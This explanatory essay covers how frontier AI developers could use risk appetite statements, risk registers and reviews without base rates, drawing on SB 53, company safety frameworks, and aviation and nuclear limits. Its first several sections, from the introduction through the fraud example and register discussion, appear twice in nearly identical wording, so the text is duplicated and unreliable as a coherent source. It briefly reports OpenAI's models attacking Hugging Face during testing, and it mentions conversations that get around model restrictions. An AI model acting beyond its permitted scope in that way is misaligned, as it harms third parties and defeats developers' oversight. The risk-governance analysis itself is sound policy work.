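# Risk appetite statements, risk registers and risk reviews for frontier AI developers, when catastrophes have no base rate

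## What are the three tools, and what does a base rate do for them?

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the practice of managing all of a company's risks through one process that reports to senior management and the board. Without it, a large company tends to leave each risk to the department closest to it, and nobody adds the risks up. ERM relies largely on three tools. A risk appetite statement sets out how much risk the company accepts, a risk register lists what could go wrong, and in a risk review the company reassesses that list at set intervals. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, could use the same tools for catastrophic risks. But the tools work best on events that happen fairly often, such as fraud or loan defaults, and there is no stock of past AI catastrophes to count.

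### Appetite, register and review

Much of the vocabulary comes from COSO, a committee sponsored by five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) describes ERM as the culture, capabilities and practices that an organisation builds into choosing a strategy and carrying it out. It says ERM is not a department and is more than an inventory of risks. The three tools correspond fairly directly to its twenty principles. One principle is to define a risk appetite, several cover identifying, assessing and prioritising risks, and three cover review. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the international standard that practitioners call ISO 31000, covers similar ground as a sequence of steps, from identifying risks through analysing and treating them to monitoring them. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*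 (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts COSO and ISO among the frameworks with broadly similar approaches, so it matters little which one a company picks.

**Risk appetite** is the kinds and broad amount of risk an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. This is close to COSO's wording, which NIST reproduces in its glossary entry *Risk Appetite*. Banking regulators wanted a tighter definition. In 2011 the Financial Stability Board, which sets common expectations for the supervision of large banks, noted that few institutions had a framework they could act on and measure. Its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) therefore place appetite inside "risk capacity", the most risk a bank could carry before breaching its capital requirements or its obligations to depositors and others.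 A risk appetite statement puts this appetite in writing. It combines numbers with plain sentences on which risks the bank takes or avoids and why, and the board has to approve it.

**Risk tolerance** is most usefully defined as the level of a particular risk that the organisation must not exceed, preferably expressed as a probability and a severity per year. The Financial Stability Board instead uses the term "risk limits", which divide the overall appetite among business lines and types of risk. In an undated summary, COSO defines tolerance as the acceptable variation in performance around an objective. AI sources often use "risk threshold" or "acceptance criterion" instead.

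A **risk register** is a maintained list of identified risks, each with an owner, a level, safeguards and planned actions. The final draft of ISO's companion vocabulary, *Risk management* (2021), defines a risk owner as someone with both the accountability and the authority to manage the risk, so an analyst who only updates the register doesn't qualify. A good register gives both the inherent risk, which is the level before safeguards, and the residual risk, which is the level left after them. Bankers call these gross and net exposure. Departments keep their own registers, and management merges them into a shorter, ranked list for the organization's top leaders.

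A **periodic risk review** is a scheduled reassessment of the risks, the safeguards and the decisions based on them. Under COSO's principles, reviewers should look at substantial changes in the business, at performance, and at the risk management process.

### Ten years of payment fraud

A hypothetical online retailer has kept records for ten years. In that time, its screening software blocked 160 large fraudulent payments and missed another 40, which cost $50,000 each on average. These records give the retailer a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Here, the base rate is 20 attempts a year, of which 4 succeed.

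Those numbers fill in the register almost by themselves. The inherent risk is 20 frauds and $1 million a year. The residual risk is 4 frauds and $200,000. The gap between them also measures the safeguard, since the software stops 80% of attempts. (Fraudsters would probably try more often if the software weren't there, so the inherent figure is likely a bit low.)

The history also helps the board set its risk appetite. Suppose a second, manual check would cost $300,000 a year and save $100,000 by halving the remaining losses. The board therefore decides to accept some payment fraud to keep checkout quick, and writes that into its appetite statement.

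It still needs a limit, and the base rate helps set one. If frauds succeed independently of each other at a steady average of 4 a year, the chance of exactly *k* successful frauds in a year is e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / *k*!, the Poisson formula. A limit of 4 would be close to useless, because the retailer would breach it by chance alone in about 37% of years. It would breach a limit of 8 by chance in only about 2% of years, so the board picks 8 and can treat a breach as evidence that something has gone wrong.

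A year later the reviewer counts the successful frauds again. If there were 6, the reviewer leaves the estimate alone, because an average of 4 a year produces 6 or more in about one year out of five. If there were 11, the reviewer looks for a cause, such as a broken filter or a new gang, because an average of 4 produces 11 or more only about once in 350 years. The reviewer can therefore use a single year's count to detect a badly wrong estimate, but not to prove an estimate right.

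### The same steps without a history

A retailer in its first year would have no fraud records of its own, but it could borrow rates from banks and insurers, which have counted the same kind of fraud at other shops. Estimating a risk is harder when nobody has a rate to borrow.

Now suppose a frontier developer accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that misuse of its model leads to a cyberattack costing $1 billion or more. Cyberattacks on that scale have happened, and NotPetya in 2017 is the usual example. But the NotPetya attackers had no such model to misuse, so it is doubtful whether the attack is a comparable case. A count of past attacks gives a base rate only if those attacks are comparable to the one the developer is trying to predict.

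| Step | Payment fraud (fictional) | Billion-dollar cyberattack through misuse (fictional) |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | 20 a year, from records | No count available |
| Residual risk | 4 a year, from records | No count available |
| Tolerance | At most 8 a year | At most 1 in 1,000 per year |
| Evidence after one year | A count that can expose a bad estimate | Very probably a quiet year, even if the risk is well over the limit |

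The developer can still set a tolerance, because a tolerance is a decision about what to accept. But it doesn't know whether its present safeguards put it under 1 in 1,000, or what it would take to get there. The retailer knew it could keep to 8 frauds because it nearly always had.

The standards don't forbid the developer from writing an expert's guess in the likelihood column, and ISO defines likelihood to include subjective judgments as well as measured frequencies. But a yearly review can hardly check that guess. The chance of a year without the attack is 99.9% if the true risk is 1 in 1,000 per year, and still 98% if it is 1 in 50, twenty times the limit. A reviewer therefore learns almost nothing from a quiet year about which risk is the true one, and the developer can go on breaching its own limit for a long time without anyone noticing.

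The safeguards are hard to score for a similar reason. The developer can count the misuse attempts that its filters block, much as the retailer counts blocked payments, but not how many of those attempts would have ended in a billion dollars of damage. Probably almost none would have, and a filter that stops 99% of the amateurs could still miss the one group capable of causing that much damage.

The other parts of the tools don't depend on counting past events. A developer can name a risk's owner, list its safeguards, commit to planned actions and set a date for the next review without any such history. I think this is why the tools can look sound from the outside when the base rate is missing, since most of the register's columns are still filled in.

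## What are the three tools, and what does a base rate do for them?

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the practice of managing all of a company's risks through one process that reports to senior management and the board. Without it, a large company tends to leave each risk to the department nearest to it, and nobody adds the risks up. ERM relies largely on three tools. A risk appetite statement sets out how much risk the company accepts, a risk register lists what could go wrong, and a risk review reassesses that list at set intervals. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, could use the same tools for catastrophic risks. But the tools work best on events that happen fairly often, such as fraud or loan defaults, and there is no set of past AI catastrophes to count.

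### Appetite, register and review

Much of the vocabulary comes from COSO, a committee sponsored by five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) describes ERM as the culture, capabilities and practices that an organisation builds into choosing a strategy and carrying it out, rather than as a department or just an inventory of risks. The three tools map fairly directly onto its twenty principles. One principle is to define a risk appetite, several cover identifying, assessing and prioritising risks, and three cover review. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the international standard that practitioners call ISO 31000, covers similar ground, from identifying risks to analysing, treating and monitoring them. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, guidance from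 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), count COSO and ISO among the frameworks with broadly similar approaches, so a company's choice between them matters little.

Risk appetite is the kinds and broad amount of risk an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. This wording is close to COSO's, which NIST reproduces in its glossary entry *Risk Appetite*. Banking regulators wanted a tighter definition. In 2011 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that works on the supervision of large banks, noted that appetite frameworks which banks and supervisors could act on and measure were not yet widespread. Its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) therefore place appetite inside "risk capacity", the most risk a bank could carry before it broke its capital requirements or its obligations to depositors and others. The appetite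 statement, which the board must approve, puts the bank's appetite in writing, using numbers and plain sentences on which risks the bank takes or avoids and why.

Sources differ on what "risk tolerance" means and whether to use the term. Its useful meaning is the level of a particular risk that the organisation must not exceed, preferably given as a probability and a severity per year. The Financial Stability Board instead uses "risk limits", which divide the overall appetite among business lines and types of risk. An undated COSO summary defines tolerance as the acceptable variation in performance around an objective. Some sources use "risk threshold" or "acceptance criterion".

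A risk register is a maintained list of identified risks, each with an owner, a level, safeguards and planned actions. ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of its companion vocabulary, defines a risk owner as someone with both the accountability and the authority to manage the risk, so a junior analyst who only updates the spreadsheet doesn't qualify. A good register gives both the inherent risk, which is the level before safeguards, and the residual risk, which is the level after them. Bank regulators' nearest terms are gross and net exposure. Departments keep their own registers, and management merges these into a shorter, ranked list for the organization's leaders.

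A periodic risk review is a scheduled reassessment of the risks, the safeguards and the decisions based on them. Under COSO's principles, organisations should review substantial changes, performance and the risk management process.

### Ten years of payment fraud

In a hypothetical example, an online retailer has kept records for ten years. Its screening software blocked 160 large fraudulent payments over that period and missed 40, which cost an average of $50,000 each. From these records, the retailer can calculate a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. It has averaged 20 attempts a year, of which 4 succeeded.

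Those numbers fill in the register almost by themselves. The inherent risk is 20 frauds and $1 million a year. The residual risk is 4 frauds and $200,000. The gap between them also measures the safeguard, since the software stops 80% of attempts. (Fraudsters would probably try more often if the software weren't there, so the inherent figure is likely a bit low.)

The board can also use this history to set its risk appetite. Suppose a second, manual check would cost $300,000 a year and halve the remaining losses, saving $100,000. The board therefore accepts some payment fraud in exchange for a quick checkout, and writes that into its appetite statement.

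The retailer still needs a limit, and the base rate shows how often it would exceed a given limit by chance. If frauds succeed independently of each other at a steady average of 4 a year, the chance of exactly *k* successful frauds in a year is e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / *k*!, the Poisson formula. A limit of 4 would be close to useless, because the retailer would exceed it in about 37% of years with nothing having gone wrong. It would exceed a limit of 8 by chance in only about 2% of years. The board picks 8, so that a breach is good reason to suspect that something has gone wrong.

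A year later the reviewer counts the successful frauds again. One year's count can show that the estimate is badly wrong, though it can't prove the estimate right. If there were 6 frauds, the reviewer leaves the estimate alone, because an average of 4 a year produces 6 or more in roughly one year out of five. If there were 11, the reviewer looks for a broken filter or a new gang, because the same average produces 11 or more about once in 350 years.

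### The same steps without a history

A retailer in its first year has no fraud records of its own, but it could use rates from banks and insurers, which have counted the same kind of fraud at other shops. The problem is harder when nobody has a rate.

An invented frontier developer, again with fictional figures, accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that misuse of its model leads to a cyberattack costing $1 billion or more. Cyberattacks on that scale have happened, and NotPetya in 2017 is the usual example. But its attackers had no such model to misuse, so it is doubtful whether NotPetya is a comparable case, and a count isn't a base rate unless the cases are comparable.

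| Step | Payment fraud (fictional) | Billion-dollar cyberattack through misuse (fictional) |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | 20 a year, from records | No count available |
| Residual risk | 4 a year, from records | No count available |
| Tolerance | At most 8 a year | At most 1 in 1,000 per year |
| Evidence after one year | A count that can expose a bad estimate | Very probably a quiet year, even if the risk is well over the limit |

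The developer can still set a tolerance, because a tolerance is a decision about what to accept. The retailer knew it could keep to 8 frauds because it nearly always had, but the developer doesn't know whether its present safeguards keep the risk under 1 in 1,000, or what it would take to get it that low.

The developer can write an expert's guess in the likelihood column, because ISO's definition of likelihood covers subjective judgments as well as measured frequencies. But a review can do little to check that guess. If the true risk of the attack is 1 in 1,000 per year, which is the developer's limit, the chance of a year without the attack is 99.9%. If the true risk is 1 in 50, twenty times the limit, that chance is still 98%. A reviewer who sees a year without the attack learns almost nothing about which risk is the true one, so the developer can exceed its own limit for a long time without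 anyone noticing.

The safeguards are hard to score for a similar reason. The developer can count the misuse attempts that its filters block, much as the retailer counts blocked payments, but it can't count how many of those attempts would have caused a billion dollars of damage. Probably almost none would have, and a filter that stops 99% of amateurs could still miss the one group capable of causing that much damage.

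The other parts of these tools don't depend on counting past events. A developer with no such history can still name an owner for each risk, list its safeguards, commit to planned actions and set a date for the next review. A register can therefore look sound to an outsider even without a base rate, because most of its columns are filled in.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the heavier duties apply to these large developers.

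The same law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier version set the threshold for deaths and injuries at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

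That middle clause matters for the invented developer, whose billion-dollar threshold resembles the statutory one. If human criminals direct the attack and use the model as a helper, the incident arguably falls outside the law's definition, so a company that copied that definition into its register could miss the risk it set its tolerance for. A tolerance also needs both a severity and a probability, but the law specifies only the severity because it doesn't quantify "material".

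The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was published in September 2023 and defined catastrophic risks in ordinary language. It described them as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That dollar figure is hundreds of times California's threshold. The causal test is also stricter, since SB 53 requires only a material contribution. But Anthropic's definition doesn't list the forms a catastrophe must take to qualify, so it would still cover a route to disaster that nobody thought of in 2023. The statutory figures are easier to apply in a risk register, but the open wording is a safer guide for identifying what might go wrong.

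Neither definition fits well with what companies normally mean by risk. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and in ordinary ERM the objectives are the organisation's own. The retailer bears its own fraud losses, but most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who had no say in the developer's risk appetite. This is one reason *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes the outline of its review from ISO 31000 but prioritises ISO/IEC Guide 51 for content. Guide 51 is a safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people.

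### Where frontier safety frameworks came from

Developers had meanwhile created frontier safety frameworks, which are published accounts of how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's 2023 policy set the pattern of testing each model for dangerous abilities and requiring stronger safeguards at set levels of ability, called capability thresholds. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say at what point a severe risk would become intolerable. SB 53 has since made a framework compulsory for large frontier developers, who must also describe their approach to incorporating national and international standards.

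That last duty addresses a real gap. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that these practices are evolving in a vacuum, and that the people who write AI risk management guidelines are giving old ideas such as risk assessment new names like "red-teaming" and "evaluations". The relabelling is only a nuisance. The more serious criticism is that developers start from the technology and skip the full scenario, including who would want to cause the harm and what obstacles they would face, so they can overestimate a risk as easily as underestimate it. The commentary is an opinion piece and isn't based on a survey of the frameworks, but Ziosi and colleagues did review the literature and reached a compatible conclusion, that emerging frontier practice is often out of line with established risk management and may even undermine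 it.

Their review, with 29 authors, goes through risk management stage by stage and sorts the open problems into three classes: those where scientists and engineers have not reached consensus, those that do not fit or that challenge the established frameworks, and those where consensus exists but developers implement it poorly. Each class needs a different remedy, and the invented developer's problems can be sorted the same way. Its empty likelihood column looks like a lack of scientific consensus, as nobody has an agreed method for filling it. A framework that limits a model's abilities, where ERM would expect a limit on the probability of harm, belongs to the second class. If a risk has no owner, that is poor implementation; the commentator in AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that assigning an owner to each risk area was not yet standard practice in AI.

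Ziosi and colleagues warn that a short list of problems in some area may only mean that researchers understand the area too poorly to state its problems. Their stages cover how a developer sets its criteria and decides what to accept, which is the subject of the appetite statement. To keep the work manageable, they left out monitoring and review, and recording and reporting, which make up much of what a register and a periodic review are for.

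## How can a developer state how much catastrophic risk it accepts?

A developer that releases a capable model accepts some risk, whether or not it writes down how much. The invented developer states its limit, also fictional, as a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a billion-dollar cyberattack through misuse of its models. Real developers rarely state a probability. Most name an ability that calls for stronger safeguards, some name an outcome they want to prevent, and a few compare themselves with their competitors.

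### Six ways to word a limit

| Form | How the invented developer could word it (fictional) | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Zero appetite | We have no appetite for catastrophic cyberattacks. | Whether to release anything at all |
| Qualitative scenario | Our model must not help criminals shut down a national payment system. | How likely is too likely |
| Probability bound on a scenario | The chance of such a shutdown must stay below 1 in 1,000 per year. | How bad a shutdown has to be to count |
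| Probability and severity per year | The chance that misuse leads to a cyberattack costing $1 billion or more must not exceed 1 in 1,000 per year. | How to estimate the chance |
| Capability threshold | We need stronger safeguards once the model can break into well-defended companies unaided. | How much risk that ability brings |
| Marginal-risk test | Our release must not raise the yearly chance of such an attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. | What to compare the release with |

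A statement of zero appetite for catastrophic risk doesn't help a developer decide which models to release. Any capable model carries some chance of catastrophic misuse, so a developer that took the statement literally would release nothing. If it releases a model anyway, its staff can't tell from the statement whether a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that companies necessarily accept some risk when they decide to train or deploy a frontier AI system. Zero appetite does make sense for conduct that the company fully controls, such as hiding test results from the board.

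A scenario at least tells staff what to look out for. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching a probability to it, such as a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The paper offers this as a short-term solution for harms that are hard to quantify. But "damage" could mean a few hours without a water company's billing system or a month without electricity, and a developer that accepts a 10% chance of the second is accepting much more risk.

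In the long term, Campos and colleagues want developers to multiply probability by severity, but the product can hide the difference between a catastrophe and a smaller, likelier loss. A 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing $1 billion and a 1 in 10 chance of losing $10 million both have an expected loss of $1 million a year, but only the first is a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators more often set several pairs of probability and severity, at least for deaths. The invented developer has only one pair, so the same limit applies to a $1 billion attack and a $100 billion attack. It would do well to add a second, stricter limit for the larger attack. It should also say what "per year" covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would suit the business cycle, but they warn that a biological weapon may take several years to develop and would then fall outside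 that period.

The leading developers mostly use capability thresholds to state how much risk they accept. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The great advantage of capability thresholds is that evaluators can test whether a model has reached them. But the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well their targets defend themselves, so the risk at a given threshold can change greatly from one year to the next.

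A marginal-risk test measures only the risk that one developer adds. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer it for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, provided the developer states the increase in absolute terms. (A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more additional deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.) They also note that nobody has settled whether the baseline should include competitors' models. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and together these raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack by 1 percentage point (made-up figures). If one company withdrew its model, the attackers would use another. Each company can then truthfully report a marginal risk of about zero, and no company is accountable for the 1-point increase. The invented developer avoids this by counting every such attack that misuses its own model, even if the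 attackers could have done the same with a rival's model.

### Arguments for and against a numerical limit

Koessler and colleagues call a risk tolerance a "risk threshold". They favor having one mainly because it concerns harm to society directly, whereas a company may set a capability threshold for an ability that turns out to be harmless. A risk threshold also lets a company compare its cyber and biological risks in the same unit and spend its safety budget accordingly, although they concede that risk estimates alone would allow this.

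They also argue that a limit ties the estimate to a decision, so the company can't commission an estimate and then ignore it. They add that because the company sets the limit beforehand, it can't respond to a high estimate by deciding that this much risk was acceptable all along. A limit on risk also appeals to regulators because it doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, so it won't lock in methods that soon go out of date.

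The main argument against setting a limit on catastrophic risk is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. Past incidents supply little data, experts understand the systems poorly, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to attack. Critics also object that AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology whose makers can't foresee or answer for every use. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can restrict a limit to certain harms, such as large-scale harm from a single event with no downstream developer to hold accountable. Setting a limit also requires deciding how much a life is worth and how cautious to be under uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues have a less complete answer to this problem, but they point out that companies already make these judgements implicitly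 each time they release a model.

The remaining objection partly weakens the argument about hindsight. Once the limit is fixed, a company under pressure can understate the risk instead, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to check its estimate against. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors, or having each assessor estimate only one step of a scenario. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate the AI's effect on acquiring the pathogen and another its effect on releasing it. This would make it harder for any one assessor to skew the overall estimate, but the company would still choose the assessors and the steps.

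Koessler and colleagues also distinguish two ways to use a risk limit. In direct use, the company estimates the risk before each major decision, such as a release, and compares the estimate with the limit. In indirect use, it works out in advance which capabilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back under, then tests for those capabilities. Other industries mostly use their limits directly. For AI, Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on indirect use, with direct use as an extra check in case a capability threshold is wrong or out of date. The limit should not settle the decision alone in either case. Exceeding it might instead oblige the company to notify its board or run more tests.

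This is a sensible compromise, but indirect use still needs the unreliable estimate. The company makes that estimate earlier, with more time and less pressure from a release date, but a mistake in it persists until someone revises the capability threshold.

### From a tolerance to a test score and a safeguard

Campos and colleagues at the AI risk organisation SaferAI give the fullest account of how to carry out the indirect approach. They treat the tolerance as a budget that the developer divides among the abilities it wants to build. A developer that focuses on coding would allocate more of it to the risk of cyber misuse. The developer then builds a risk model, which sets out step by step how a harm could happen and gives each step a probability or quantity.

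Next, the developer needs a key risk indicator (KRI), a measurable sign that the risk is rising. Campos and colleagues propose asking experts which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. The experts would take part in a Delphi survey, in which they answer separately, see the group's answers and then revise their own. Tasks chosen this way form a benchmark, and a given score on it becomes the KRI threshold. Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, the threshold is tied to a real-world effect that the experts have agreed on.

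For each KRI threshold, the developer sets a threshold on a key control indicator (KCI), a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. Some KCIs concern containment, such as how hard the model is to steal, and others concern deployment, such as how many conversations a month get around the model's restrictions. A third kind would measure the evidence that the model won't cause harm of its own accord, but Campos and colleagues noted in early 2025 that nobody had yet shown how to provide strong assurance of that. The developer monitors the KRIs and KCIs throughout training and deployment. If a model reaches the KRI threshold and the safeguards can't meet the matching KCI threshold, development stops until they can.

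The tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold depend on each other, so fixing any two determines the third. A simple case shows why. Let *p* be the yearly probability of the attack without safeguards, *s* the share of otherwise successful attacks that the safeguards stop, and *T* the tolerance. The residual risk is *p*(1 − *s*). To keep it within *T*, the developer needs *s* to be at least 1 − *T*/*p*. With the invented developer's tolerance of 1 in 1,000, and some further fictional figures, this gives:

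| Score on the developer's hacking test (fictional) | Yearly chance of the attack without safeguards (fictional) | Share of otherwise successful attacks that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in 1,000 | 0% |
| 60% | 1 in 200 | 80% |
| 75% | 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 90% | 1 in 20 | 98% |

The developer can also read the table from right to left. If its best safeguards stop 80% of such attacks, it has to hold back any model that scores above 60%. Campos and colleagues think developers are usually in this position, because they have few safeguards against the worst risks and can mainly vary the capabilities. The values in the third column are also hard to measure, since a filter's success against ordinary misuse may be a poor guide to its success against the few attackers who matter here.

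Campos and colleagues give a fictional example. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, the developer must maintain "security level 3" to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. The security levels come from a separate scheme for protecting models against theft, which is only one route to the harm. A criminal who can misuse the model through an ordinary paid account has no need to steal it, so the developer would also need a deployment KCI.

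There is also no evidence yet for the 60% or the 1%. In a footnote, Campos and colleagues admit that linking capabilities to risks in this way remains challenging with current methods. They still want the result to bind the developer, to the point of halting development, whereas Koessler and colleagues want it only to inform the decision. Which of them is right depends largely on how far off the estimates are likely to be. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the table above could require a 90% effective safeguard where none was necessary, or no safeguard where one that effective was needed. The second error is much worse, which is a reason to keep the requirement to halt and set the thresholds with a wide margin.

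### Where the limits in aviation and nuclear power came from

Other industries have numerical limits that an AI developer might copy. The best known comes from aviation. Under US guidance from 1988, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Campos and colleagues convert this into one catastrophe per 114,155 years of continuous flying.

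The figure is derived from a base rate. According to European guidance on the equivalent rule, past aircraft had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, and roughly a tenth of these were due to failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a target of one in ten million flight hours for all system failures together. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided the target equally among them, which limits each type of failure to one in a billion. Regulators therefore accepted a total risk a hundred times higher than that limit, or one catastrophe in about 1,140 years of continuous flying.

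The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no comparable record of reactor disasters, so it based its limit on everyday risks of death. Its safety goals, issued for trial in 1983 and made final in 1986, allow nuclear accidents to add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face, and they apply the same percentage to deaths from cancer. Americans' risk of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000 per year, so the limit for accidents comes to about 5 in 10 million. The commission also compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. These comparisons gave it a well-founded limit, but it still had to estimate each plant's risk from models of how a reactor could fail, because it had no frequent accidents to count. Koessler and colleagues cite the goals as a rare case of indirect use, since the commission uses them to judge whether plants in general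 need new requirements.

An AI developer could follow the nuclear method, but not the aviation method, which starts from an accident record that AI developers lack. Suppose billion-dollar cyberattacks from all causes happen once every five years, and the invented developer may raise that rate by at most 0.1%. Its tolerance would then be 1 in 5,000 per year, five times stricter than the one it chose. The choice of 0.1% would still be a value judgement, and the developer would still have no reliable estimate of its actual risk.

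Developers have no standard figure to copy. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. Few regulators seem to have set their limits by systematically comparing costs and benefits. The maritime industry is an exception, but it measured benefits by company revenue, which would miss much of the value of, say, a scientific discovery made with AI.

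Setting two limits may be the more useful practice to borrow. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The invented developer's single limit gives it no reason to cut a risk of 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 10,000, even if doing so would cost almost nothing.

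### What developers state today

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On risk tolerance, Meta scored highest, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. The companies did better at describing bad outcomes in words. Meta got 75% on that criterion for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud.

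No company stated its risk tolerance as a severity combined with a probability. OpenAI came fairly close. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind ties its capability thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but doesn't define "heightened risk" or "severe harm". No company documented how it would set a tolerance, either.

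SaferAI drew its criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, so a low score partly means that a company hasn't adopted SaferAI's own template. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria aspirational, and they scored only what the frameworks commit to, which may be more or less than what the companies do. The most important finding here is that the frameworks state no probability, and this doesn't depend on how Stelling and colleagues weighted the criteria.

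xAI seems at first to be an exception, because it likes numbers. Its framework refers to more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. This is a severity without a probability. The version from August 2025 also has numerical acceptance criteria for releasing a model: it should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and it should be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Both criteria measure how a model behaves in a test. A model that answers 1 in 25 restricted queries passes, whether the answers it gives away are trivial or enough to carry out an attack. The same version dropped the capability thresholds that had been in xAI's draft. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities.

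OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets High and Critical capability thresholds and requires safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the associated risks, so the risk it tolerates depends on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The breach occurred in July, when OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that much of the framework dates from 2023 and that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI placed Astra at Critical under the framework it was rewriting.

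In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety reviews at each stage from training to release. It also described safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case needs a definition of "acceptably safe". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to explain how the company's practices fit the law in California and the EU, states that the Preparedness Framework may use different definitions of catastrophic risk. A company with two definitions needs to say which one its risk tolerance refers to.

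*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its newest model, shows that the company still assesses its models against capability levels. The blogger thezvi, in a piece also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that Google's summary of the assessment leaves open whether the model has reached various thresholds. This uncertainty undermines the main advantage of capability thresholds, which is that developers can test for them. A developer needs a rule, set in advance, for what to do when tests are inconclusive. The cautious rule is to treat a threshold as crossed until tests show otherwise. OpenAI did something close to this in August, when it paused some work because Astra might turn out to be Critical.

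Some companies have also made their limits depend on their competitors. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* covers the case where another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause that let the company lower its required safeguards because its own addition to the risk would be small. Meta promises to stop development only if its model would "uniquely enable" one of its scenarios. Stelling and colleagues object that such clauses tie safety to what other companies do, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

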